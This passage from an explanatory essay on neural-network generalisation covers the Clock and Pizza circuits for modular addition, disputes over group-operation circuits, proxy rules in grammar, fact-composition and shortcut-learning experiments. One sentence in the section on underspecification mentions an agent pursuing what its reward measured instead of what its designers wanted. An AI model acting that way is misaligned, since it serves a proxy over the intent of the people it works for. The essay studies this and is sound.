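The resulting score for a candidate *c* is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

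where *p* is the modulus. The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a single circle of twelve numbers, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the Pizza's weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint, even though their sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but near-opposites get weak scores. Networks use several circles, which compensates for this because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its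 accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between the inputs.

The extra factor also makes it possible to identify the algorithm from the scores. With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention to see when each algorithm appears. An attention rate of 0 meant constant attention, 1 meant ordinary attention, and values in between gave a weighted average. They also varied the network's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each input, from 32 to 512. The circular networks mostly used the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high rates, and the boundary between the two was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the boundary was at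 a higher attention rate. They attribute this to extra width making the ordinary layers more capable while doing much less for attention. At a width of 1,024, they found a Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, though it took several tries.

The table of answers is the same for every network, but a network with strong attention can multiply easily, while one with constant attention has to use absolute values instead. Which of two general solutions is "simpler" for a network therefore depends partly on its architecture, just as the ranking of "green" and "grue" depends on the language. The designers of these networks chose the architecture, but not in order to produce the Pizza algorithm.

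There are also more than two algorithms, and the two that researchers understood best covered a minority of the successful networks. Some networks combine Clock circles and Pizza circles. Of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy on the held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

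### The dispute over permutations

Addition modulo *n* is one of many tasks based on groups. A group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and for every operation, the collection includes one that undoes it. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group. In the task for this group, the network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order.

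Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks solve every such task with one general algorithm. The algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. For five objects, the simplest example assigns each operation a 5 × 5 grid of 0s and 1s that records which object goes where. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

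For the 5 × 5 grids, that sum counts the objects that return to their starting places. It is five if the candidate is correct, because undoing it returns every object, and at most three otherwise. Most networks seemed to use a slightly compressed, four-dimensional version of this representation, often with a one-dimensional one that indicates whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

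The evidence looked strong. In the network the team studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in all 120 scores. Replacing the relevant neuron activity with the matrix entries the theory predicted reduced the loss by 70%. The team found similar signs in networks trained on seven groups.

Chughtai and colleagues use these networks to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar internals. In the strong version of the hypothesis, the same circuits appear every time. In the weak version, the circuits vary but follow common principles. Their results support the weak version. Fifty networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied in how many representations they learned and which ones.

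The networks tended to learn simpler, low-dimensional representations, but they often learned higher-dimensional ones. Of the two four-dimensional representations, they more often learned the one that performs worse for a given weight norm. This result fits poorly with the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, which is based on the ratio of performance to weight norm. Their account explains why a general circuit can displace a memorising one, but it doesn't reliably predict which general circuit a network will learn.

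In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the trivial one-dimensional case. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted its inputs into cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

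A group of neurons can check whether the combined rearrangement belongs to that coset. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in one particular place to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if the intermediate place is that particular place. The network can give the five places values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input, and the same values with opposite signs for the other. If the two places match, their values sum to zero. Otherwise the sum is nonzero, which rules the coset out. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the answer.

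The same networks can support both accounts because an algorithm that only counts shared cosets can produce the scores that matrix multiplication predicts. Suppose the network scores each candidate by counting the objects that the candidate and the true answer put in the same place. That count equals the diagonal sum in the 5 × 5 version of the matrix account, and Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link. The scores' close fit to the representation theory therefore couldn't show that the network was multiplying matrices.

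To test the coset account against the matrix account, Stander and colleagues changed the networks in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons should destroy the cancellation, and it reduced accuracy to zero. Flipping both signs should preserve the cancellation, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the neurons' usual response with an absolute value should make the coset checks cleaner, and the loss fell. The matrix account gives no reason to expect the last result. The coset account has better evidence, but this doesn't show that it is complete.

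Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams had overlooked part of the structure. In their account, the networks do use the matrices, but the matrices work by shuffling a small, fixed set of vectors, which ties them to cosets. They also set a stricter test, which is that a good explanation should let a computer prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy faster than by trying every input. For rearrangements of five objects, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than the exhaustive check. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Even with their own explanation, the other 55% of networks fell short of the 95% guarantee, on a task with only 14,400 possible inputs.

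### A shared template

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the algorithms of other networks are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem breaks one large sum into several small ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. To compute 10 + 5 modulo 12, we can add the remainders separately, which gives 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3 and 2 + 1 = 3 modulo 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 3, so the answer is 3. Each small sum narrows the answer to a coset, which here is the set of numbers that share a remainder, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

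This can't work directly for 59 or 113, because they are prime. But a neuron tuned to one frequency responds most strongly to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, a set McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different approximate coset around the right answer, and with enough frequencies, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

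The number of frequencies required grows slowly. The team proves that *m* random frequencies separate the right answer from all the wrong ones by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where *n* is the modulus and each wave contributes at most 1 to the score. For *n* = 113, with δ = 0.1 and an even chance of success, four frequencies are enough. A modulus a thousand times as large needs ten. In the team's experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for prime and composite moduli alike. There was one known exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about *n*/2 frequencies.

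*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a similar idea geometrically. If each of the two numbers being added is a point on a circle, the pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and addition maps the torus onto a single circle. The paper hypothesizes that different architectures compute this same map through different intermediate steps.

These proposals are compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues found, because they describe the networks more abstractly. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a standard search procedure that one programmer implements with a list and another with a queue. The case for convergence at that level is fairly good, though the mathematics assumes that each neuron follows one frequency, which may not hold for all the networks without circular embeddings. At a more detailed level, the networks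 don't converge, since they differ in which frequencies or representations they use, how many they use, and whether they combine the inputs by multiplying or averaging.

### When the algorithm matters

Training on a table with gaps produced networks that fill the gaps correctly, using methods, including trigonometry, that took researchers months or years to work out. If the intended solution is the function, training reached it. The experimenters did not intend any particular algorithm, and the variety of algorithms the networks learned suggests that training would not reliably have found one if they had.

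Which algorithm is used makes no difference to a user of the table, because the addition table, like the division table, has no inputs beyond its training and test cells. But the algorithm does matter in some circumstances.

One is interference with the computation. Modulo 59, the first factor in the Pizza's score drops to about 0.03 for the most nearly opposite pairs on a circle, so a little noise can swamp that circle's contribution. The Clock has no such weak pairs. Knowing the algorithm also helps explain why some noise does more harm. In the permutation networks, Stander and colleagues added random noise with the same spread but different averages. Noise that averaged +1 reduced accuracy to 88%, while noise that averaged −1 left it at 98%. They take this as a sign that the coset checks use zero as a threshold. A plausible reason is that the neurons pass on an accidental positive value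 but suppress a negative one.

The two algorithms can give different answers on inputs from outside the table. A user can't type such an input, since the network has no symbol for 113, but a researcher can write new coordinates directly into the network. In the twelve-number example, a researcher could double the distance of 10 from the centre without changing its direction. An ideal Clock multiplies the coordinates, so the result is twice as long but still points to 3. An ideal Pizza averages them, so the midpoint moves towards 10. Its direction is now about 276°, which doubles to 552°, or 192°, and the nearest number is 6. Both algorithms give 3 for the original sum, and the table doesn't determine which answer is right for the altered one.

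Real networks are less tidy than these ideal versions. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) tests a modulo-113 transformer on coordinates off the circle. If the circuit multiplied its inputs, changing one while holding the other fixed would only rotate and rescale the result. The paper instead describes distorted angles and, in places, reversed orientation. Multiplication is therefore a good description of what the network does with the 113 points it was trained on, but it doesn't reliably predict what the network would do with other points.

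The algorithm also matters to anyone who checks a network by inspecting its internals. When there are only 12,769 inputs, it is easier to try them all. Inspection becomes attractive when that is impossible, but a wrong account of the algorithm can then give false confidence about untested inputs. Even the right mathematics can be hard to recognise. Earlier researchers reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, without the clear structure found in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a version of the Clock in such networks after relabelling the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The numbers form a circle again when they are listed by exponent. An inspector who kept them in their usual order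 would have seen no method in the network, although its answers were correct.

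## Rules that agree on every training example and differ elsewhere

The Clock and the Pizza differ only on inputs that no user can supply. In most other tasks, users will run into cases where rules that fit the training data give different answers. For example, an image classifier may respond to the background instead of the animal, and an agent may pursue what its reward measured instead of what its designers wanted.

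Test accuracy normally measures only whether a rule gives the right answers on new inputs from the training distribution. A rule is general outside that distribution if it also gives the right answers on kinds of input that training did not sample.

Underspecification occurs when several rules fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate it with a made-up word. Someone shows a learner a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", which could mean "triangle" or "blue object". The learner's conclusion depends on its inductive biases, the factors that lead it to one generalisation over another. Simplicity bias is one of these. More blue triangles would not settle the meaning, but one red triangle would if someone said whether it was a blick. The red triangle is a disambiguating example, one on which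 the intended rule and a proxy give different answers.

Whether a kind of input counts as outside the distribution depends partly on how often it occurs. If the intended rule and the proxy disagree on one in 10,000 inputs from the training source, about 90% of random test sets of 1,000 examples will contain none of those inputs. A network that follows the proxy perfectly will score 100% on those test sets.

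### A linear model with a strong proxy

A small example shows how training can remove memorisation and still favour a proxy. The example and its arithmetic are the author's own and do not come from a published paper.

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are *n* training examples, and the right answer to each is +1 or −1. The input contains three kinds of numbers:

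- Each example has a private entry, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. The weight on it can only store that example's answer.
- The intended feature equals the right answer times *s*.
- The proxy feature equals the right answer times *t* on every training example.

The strengths *s* and *t* determine how much output the model gets from a given weight. Let *a* be the weight on the intended feature, *b* the weight on the proxy and *m* the size of each private weight. The model fits the training data exactly if

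*m* + *sa* + *tb* = 1

Many combinations satisfy this. A weak weight decay favours the one with the smallest norm, which minimises *nm*² + *a*² + *b*². At that minimum, shifting a little of the output from one source to another cannot reduce the total. An extra bit of output adds to the sum of squares in proportion to *nm* if it comes from the private weights, to *a*/*s* if it comes from the intended feature and to *b*/*t* if it comes from the proxy. These three quantities must therefore be equal, which means that memorisation, the intended feature and the proxy share the output in the ratio

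1/*n* : *s*² : *t*²

With *s* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.3, the shares are:

| Training examples | Memorisation | Intended feature | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 100 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |

Memorisation disappears as the dataset grows, much as the efficiency account of grokking suggests. But the proxy's share stays nine times the intended feature's, because their ratio doesn't depend on *n*. On a new input where the features agree, the output rises from 0.5 with 10 training examples to 0.999 with 10,000. When they disagree, the model is wrong in every row of the table, and the wrong answer is twice as strong with 10,000 examples as with 10.

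Now add *k* disambiguating examples, on which the proxy feature has the wrong sign. If *n* is large, memorisation contributes almost nothing on the ordinary examples, so the two features together supply the whole output. Call the proxy's share *p* and the intended feature's share 1 − *p*. On a disambiguating example, the proxy subtracts its share, so the features supply only 1 − 2*p* and the private weight has to supply the missing 2*p*. The sum of squared weights is then

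4*kp*² + (1 − *p*)²/*s*² + *p*²/*t*²

which is smallest when

*p* = (1/*s*²) / (4*k* + 1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

The model answers new disagreeing inputs correctly once *p* falls below one half, which happens when

*k* > (1/*s*² − 1/*t*²) / 4

For *s* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.3, the limit is 22.2. If we don't assume that *n* is large, the number is 17.4 for 100 ordinary examples, 21.6 for 1,000 and 22.2 for a million. So about 22 disambiguating examples reverse the answer, almost regardless of how many ordinary examples there are. With 100 disambiguating examples, the proxy's share falls to about 20%.

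The number of disambiguating examples matters far more here than their proportion. To keep relying on the proxy, the model has to memorise every exception, and memorising each one increases the norm. Once the model fits the ordinary examples, they don't favour either feature.

Supporters of large datasets can reasonably argue that enough data corrects a proxy rule even if nobody has noticed it. If one example in 10,000 distinguishes the proxy from the intended rule, then 220,000 random examples contain about 22 that do. But more data doesn't help if the source never produces such an example.

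Real networks are nonlinear and build their own features during training, so the strength of a feature isn't fixed in advance. They may also stop far from the solution with the smallest norm. If some training examples are mislabelled, a few genuine exceptions would also look much like errors. The number 22 therefore doesn't carry over to any real system, but the distinction between more data and more informative data may, and grammar offers a good test of whether it does.

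### Word order or sentence structure

An English speaker turns "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules give this result. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (the auxiliaries here are "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't"). The tree-structure rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing how the phrases nest inside each other, a structure usually drawn as a tree.

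The two rules turn "The dog that doesn't bark does bite" into different questions. The tree-structure rule gives "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?", while the word-order rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the tree-structure rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing sentences that distinguish the two.

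McCoy and colleagues trained neural networks on data in which every question fitted both rules. They tested the networks on sentences where the rules disagree and counted how often the network's question began with the right auxiliary. The networks nearly always chose one of the two candidates, so a score near 0% indicates the word-order rule and a score near 100% indicates the tree-structure rule. The networks were recurrent, an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time. The team trained each design 100 times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

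Of the eight designs that learned the training task, two mostly followed the tree-structure rule, with median scores of 78% and 64%. The other six ranged from 1% to 43%. Details with no obvious connection to grammar made a large difference. One common type of unit, the GRU, keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while another, the LSTM, does not. Adding such a limit to an LSTM design raised its median score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from a GRU design lowered the score from 78% to 54%. Scores also varied with the seed, from 17% to 90% for one design.

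A second task cast doubt on even the two successes. The networks had to put a past-tense sentence such as "The dog near the cats slept" into the present tense. The verb should agree with its subject, "dog", but a word-order rule would match it to the nearest noun, "cats". Every design that read words in sequence matched the verb to the nearest noun, and their median scores were 5% or less. Only a network whose computations followed the correct sentence trees scored well on both tasks, with 99% on questions and 94% on tense. Given trees of the wrong shape, it scored 5% and 7%.

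The networks could compute either rule, and suitable data completely overrode their biases. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that fit only one of the two rules, the ordinary recurrent network and the tree network both reached 100% on questions, whether the examples supported the tree-structure rule or the word-order rule.

### A late change towards the intended rule

Transformers gave a more encouraging result, but only after long training. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained them on the same two tasks for 300,000 steps, with ten runs for each network depth. When accuracy on ordinary unseen sentences levelled off, which is when earlier researchers had stopped training, average accuracy on the disagreeing sentences was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, average accuracy on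 these sentences had reached about 80%, and several runs were close to perfect. The researchers call this late improvement structural grokking.

This effect differs from the original one in how well the network generalized before the change. In the arithmetic experiments, the network did badly on all unseen examples. In the grammar experiments, it already did well on unseen sentences of the kinds in the training questions. Further training brought it closer to the intended rule, even though no training question distinguished that rule from the one it had been following. This supports the third premise of the optimistic argument, at least for these sentences.

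The support depends on the network's depth. Most runs succeeded at an intermediate depth, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Weight norm could not explain the difference. Adjusted for depth, the norm grew in all the networks, and the shallow ones, which never learned the tree-structure rule, ended with the largest norms. Murty and colleagues predicted success better by measuring how closely a tree could approximate a network's internal computation. However, the best-fitting trees came to resemble correct grammar even in networks that failed the test, so a network can apparently represent much of the right structure without using it to form questions.

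The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five grammar tasks. Language modelling trains the network to predict every word, including those in the original statement. The other four objectives trained it to predict only the transformed sentence, a missing word or a choice from a short list. All five gave nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary test sentences in almost every case, but only language modelling gave consistently good results on sentences where the rules disagree. Its average was still only about 75% on English questions and on tense, because some runs learned the tree-structure rule fully and others did not.

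Simplicity offers a possible explanation. A language model has to predict whole sentences, and a grammar of nested phrases may describe those more compactly than one that treats a sentence as a chain of words. This could favour the rule about clauses, even though "take the first" seems simpler for the single job of choosing which auxiliary to move. Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars of both kinds on simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers tended to learn the tree-structure rule on datasets where the nested grammar had the better balance of the two, but not in a case where the chain grammar did. This is a correlation over a handful of artificial datasets, but it suggests that the simplest rule depends on everything the network has to predict, including things the designers don't care about.

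The word-order rule can remain in a network even as the tree-structure rule takes over. Ahuja and colleagues found this by removing some of a network's attention heads while leaving the remaining weights unchanged. The full network had trained for 15,000 steps and scored 30% on the disagreeing sentences. Keeping one set of heads gave a smaller network that scored 100% on them, and keeping another set gave one that scored 0% on them but was still perfect on ordinary sentences. The first part-network with the word-order rule appeared after about 6,000 steps, and the first with the tree-structure rule appeared after about 9,000. The researchers could find both for most of the rest of training.

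The same search failed on networks with random weights, which is some evidence that it did not create the rules it found. It could have created them because it used sentences on which the rules disagree. In networks with only one head per layer, the search found neither rule on average. Those networks still scored about 70% on the disagreeing sentences, and it is unclear what rule they followed.

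The team then added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the 100,000 existing ones. The network learned the tree-structure rule within a few thousand steps, and an extensive search found no part-network that followed the word-order rule. When the added examples favoured the word-order rule instead, the search found no part-network that followed the tree-structure rule. So a network trained on ambiguous data can score well while still containing a working copy of the wrong rule, and adding disambiguating data seems to prevent this. The experiment doesn't show how few disambiguating examples would have been enough.

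### The data mix and the random seed

Training data can affect which rule a network learns even when no training question distinguishes between the rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied the practice sentences that earlier teams had mixed into the training data. The network only had to copy these sentences, so they could include statements like "The dog that doesn't bark does bite" without revealing how to turn them into questions. In that example, a clause interrupts the main clause, which linguists call centre embedding. In a right-branching sentence, such as "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep", the extra clause comes at the end.

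The researchers trained 50 networks with different seeds on each version of the data. None of the 50 learned the tree-structure rule when they had no centre-embedded sentences to copy, even if they copied right-branching ones. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the tree-structure rule. Accuracy on ordinary test questions was 100% in every case.

A likely reason is that centre embedding separates a verb from its subject by a variable distance. A network can handle most right-branching sentences by predicting each word from the few words before it, but it needs something closer to a tree to connect a subject and verb across an interruption. It can then use that structure for questions too. This agrees with Ahuja and colleagues' explanation, since the copied sentences change which grammar describes all the data more simply.

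In the tense task, Qin and colleagues directly varied the share of centre-embedded sentences in the training data. When the share was 5%, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching sentences where the two rules disagree. As it rose to 50%, most networks succeeded on both kinds.

Mixed data produced less predictable results. The team measured accuracy on the disagreeing questions every 2,000 steps and added up the changes between measurements. Some runs settled, always at either 100% or 0%, while others kept swinging between high and low scores. With 10% right-branching sentences among the copied statements, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%, so the seed alone could determine which rule a network learned. The loss and ordinary test accuracy were steady in all runs and did not reveal these differences.

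A developer could train several networks and look for inputs on which they disagree. This would reveal some underspecification, but agreement would be weak evidence that the networks had learned the intended rule. All 50 networks trained without centre-embedded sentences failed the same test, so comparing them might never have exposed the problem. The variety of the data also mattered, separately from the mix. When the data had few distinct sentence structures, the networks memorised individual patterns and followed neither rule reliably.

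All these experiments used small vocabularies and small networks trained from scratch. Ahuja and colleagues avoided networks pretrained on ordinary text because earlier work had found that such pretraining can produce a bias towards tree structure. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often a large language model would learn the wrong grammar rule.

### Combining facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that the form of a task can determine whether grokking leads to a rule that works outside the training distribution. They trained transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from them. The transformers had to give each conclusion without writing out any steps.

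In the composition task, the network had to chain two facts. From "Ann's boss is Bob" and "Bob lives in Rome", it should conclude that Ann's boss lives in Rome. The training set contained all 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The researchers also drew conclusions from 95% of the facts, held some of these conclusions back for an ordinary test, and trained the network on the rest. The out-of-distribution test asked for conclusions from the other 5%, which had appeared in training only as individual facts.

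The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on the ordinary test was at most 9.2%. Training for around 50 times as long raised that accuracy to nearly 100%, an example of grokking. Accuracy on conclusions from the set-aside facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

They traced the failure by copying internal values from a run on one question into a run on another and checking whether the answer changed. In the eight-layer network that had grokked, the lower layers looked up the first fact to find the connecting entity, Bob in the example above. The upper layers then looked up the second fact, which required their own copy of it. Training only pushed the network to store a fact in the upper layers if that fact had been the second step in some training conclusion, and the set-aside facts never had been. On questions about those facts, the network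 still found the connecting entity, but its upper layers had no second fact to retrieve.

Wang and colleagues explain the grokking by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a rough measure of complexity. The main run had 7.2 training conclusions for each fact that could be used to draw them. Memorising everything meant storing about 314,000 items (calculated from their figures), while the general circuit needed at most two copies of the 40,000 facts, or 80,000 items.

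But the same preference for compactness works against the intended rule. Copying the 2,000 set-aside facts into the upper layers would add to the network's weights without improving its fit to any training example, so the simplest general solution leaves out the copies. In this case, a preference for simplicity helps explain both why the network stops memorising and why it does not fully learn the intended rule.

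Increasing the number of entities while keeping 9 conclusions per fact did not change the relative speed of grokking, and accuracy outside the training distribution stayed at zero. Raising the number of conclusions per fact sped up generalisation on the ordinary test. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% on that test before it had finished fitting the training data, but it still scored zero on the set-aside facts. The researchers conclude that the distribution of the data matters more for grokking than its size, and they present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

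The comparison task gave the opposite result. The network learned facts such as two people's ages and had to say who was older. After grokking, it could also compare people whose ages had appeared only as single facts in training. It could look up both facts together in the same lower layers and compare them in higher ones, so it needed only one copy of each fact and stored the set-aside facts in the same place as the others.

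A harder version of the experiment is the paper's best evidence for the optimistic reading. The researchers left out some people's ages and gave the network only a sample of comparisons between them and people with known ages. To compare two of these people, the network had to combine several facts. It got 99.3% of these questions right, compared with about 33% for guessing. It had also worked out most of the missing ages, although no training example required it to give them.

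The intended rules for composition and comparison are both simple to state in English, so that kind of simplicity does not explain the difference, but the layout of the network does. Wang and colleagues confirmed part of this by making the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so that facts learned in one half were also available in the other. This brought the compact solution closer to the intended one, and accuracy on the set-aside composition facts rose, though much more slowly than ordinary test accuracy.

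A later study, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), suggests that this change may not solve the problem. It tested whether transformers with shared weights can apply their grokked abilities to new facts, and it reports that such a network may not generalise as expected even if it has the circuit for combining facts. On familiar kinds of input, networks that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as networks that had. The paper describes grokking as the gradual connection of memorised facts to an existing structure, and it finds that grokking and forming the general circuit can each happen without the other. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how a network will handle facts it learns afterwards.

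### When the intended rule is longer

In Wang's composition task, the network learned the right operation but lacked some of the facts it needed. Sometimes the learned rule itself is wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of 0s and 1s. The intended rule accepts one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains all 31 strings of up to four digits, including the empty one, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else fits the whole training set, and it can be shorter than a rule that counts digits. But it rejects 000111 and every longer string that should qualify.

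Longer training strings would correct this, because each new balanced string lengthens the list but not the counting rule. In another of their examples, more data of the same kind would not help. The network sees diagrams with two marked points and should accept those in which the points lie on opposite sides of a ring. In every rejected training diagram, the points are on two separate rings, so the rule "accept if the points are connected" classifies both kinds of diagram correctly, however many are added.

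The standard theory does not rule out such failures. For a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits, Yang and colleagues use a bound closely related to the description-length bound given earlier. The bound requires only that the chosen rule be no longer than the intended one, so it applies equally to a shorter proxy. It also covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples.

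The paper then compares two ways for a language model to solve a problem in steps. In chain of thought, the model writes all its intermediate work into one text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a fresh text for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step, the recursive model might solve double(2) separately and return 4. Squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

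Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate the recursive rule with only a modest increase in size, so expressing the right rule is not the problem. But the longer text also contains irrelevant patterns. If a rule that reads the whole text is shorter than any rule that reads only the current subproblem, it must get at least one training subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears on its own. Otherwise, applying it to the current subproblem alone would give an equally short rule that reads only that subproblem.

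To see what happens in practice, the team trained six-layer transformers on expressions like the one above whose full working was no longer than 595 tokens (words or symbols). They then tested them on expressions that needed more:

| Length of the working, relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
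| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Within the training range, the two are indistinguishable. Just beyond it, chain-of-thought accuracy falls towards the 10% expected from guessing a digit, but that alone doesn't show which rule the model had learned. The researchers therefore planted six misleading patterns in separate training sets. In one, a value from an earlier subproblem always equalled the final answer, so the model could copy it. In another, the answer depended on whether it appeared at an odd or even position in the text.

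On ordinary test data, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% with all six patterns. When the researchers broke the link between pattern and answer, its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the answer that the pattern predicted in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to the patterns, still scored between 86% and 99.7%.

These patterns were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often similar ones arise in ordinary training data. The recursive model's designers also knew that each subproblem could be solved without the surrounding text, so they hid that text, in effect supplying information that the training examples lacked. The model's accuracy still dropped on the longest problems, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

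## When a simple cue beats a more accurate rule

In most of the grammar experiments, two rules fitted the training data equally well. In image classification, one cue is often easier to learn but less accurate than another. For instance, a classifier might recognise ducks by the water around them, since most photographs of ducks show water. Researchers call such an easy proxy a shortcut.

### Early experiments on image cues

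Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks to sort drawings of coloured shapes into three classes. They deliberately made several cues equally reliable, so that each one alone gave the right class every time. For example, the first class might contain small white triangles, the second medium red squares and the third large green ellipses. They then tested the networks on objects that mixed these features, such as a small red ellipse. A network that put this in the second class was using colour.

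Given colour, size, shape and orientation as possible cues, three kinds of network all preferred colour. Two of them followed colour almost perfectly and scored at chance on the other cues. The third, a convolutional network (a common design for images, which scans a picture with small filters), also made some use of the other cues. Without colour as a cue, size replaced it.

The preferences matched a rough measure of description length. For each cue, the researchers looked for the smallest network that could fit labels based on that cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Solutions based on colour also lay in the broadest low-loss region. When the researchers shifted a network's weights a long way and resumed training, colour-based networks returned to colour, and networks based on other cues gradually moved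 to it.

The easy cue may be one the designers would object to. When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, had already reported a more extreme preference for the simpler cue. They stacked two pictures into one image, with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly. Replacing the photograph with a random one did not change their answers, but replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were also informative, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

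In another of their experiments, the simple cue was also the less accurate one. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number predicted the label with a single cut-off point, but only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted it perfectly but needed six cut-off points, because the two classes alternated across seven bands. Small networks reached 100% test accuracy when the researchers left out the simple number. With the simple number included, test accuracy fell to about 95%, and the networks did not use the 49 perfect cues.

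These networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, which is more than a rule using only the simple number could. They had probably memorised many of the exceptions. So training ended at an inaccurate rule plus some memorised exceptions, although an exact general rule was available and the same networks could learn it. Shah and colleagues tried many training settings, and none led the networks to the exact rule, but they caution that other settings might.

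### What later work changed

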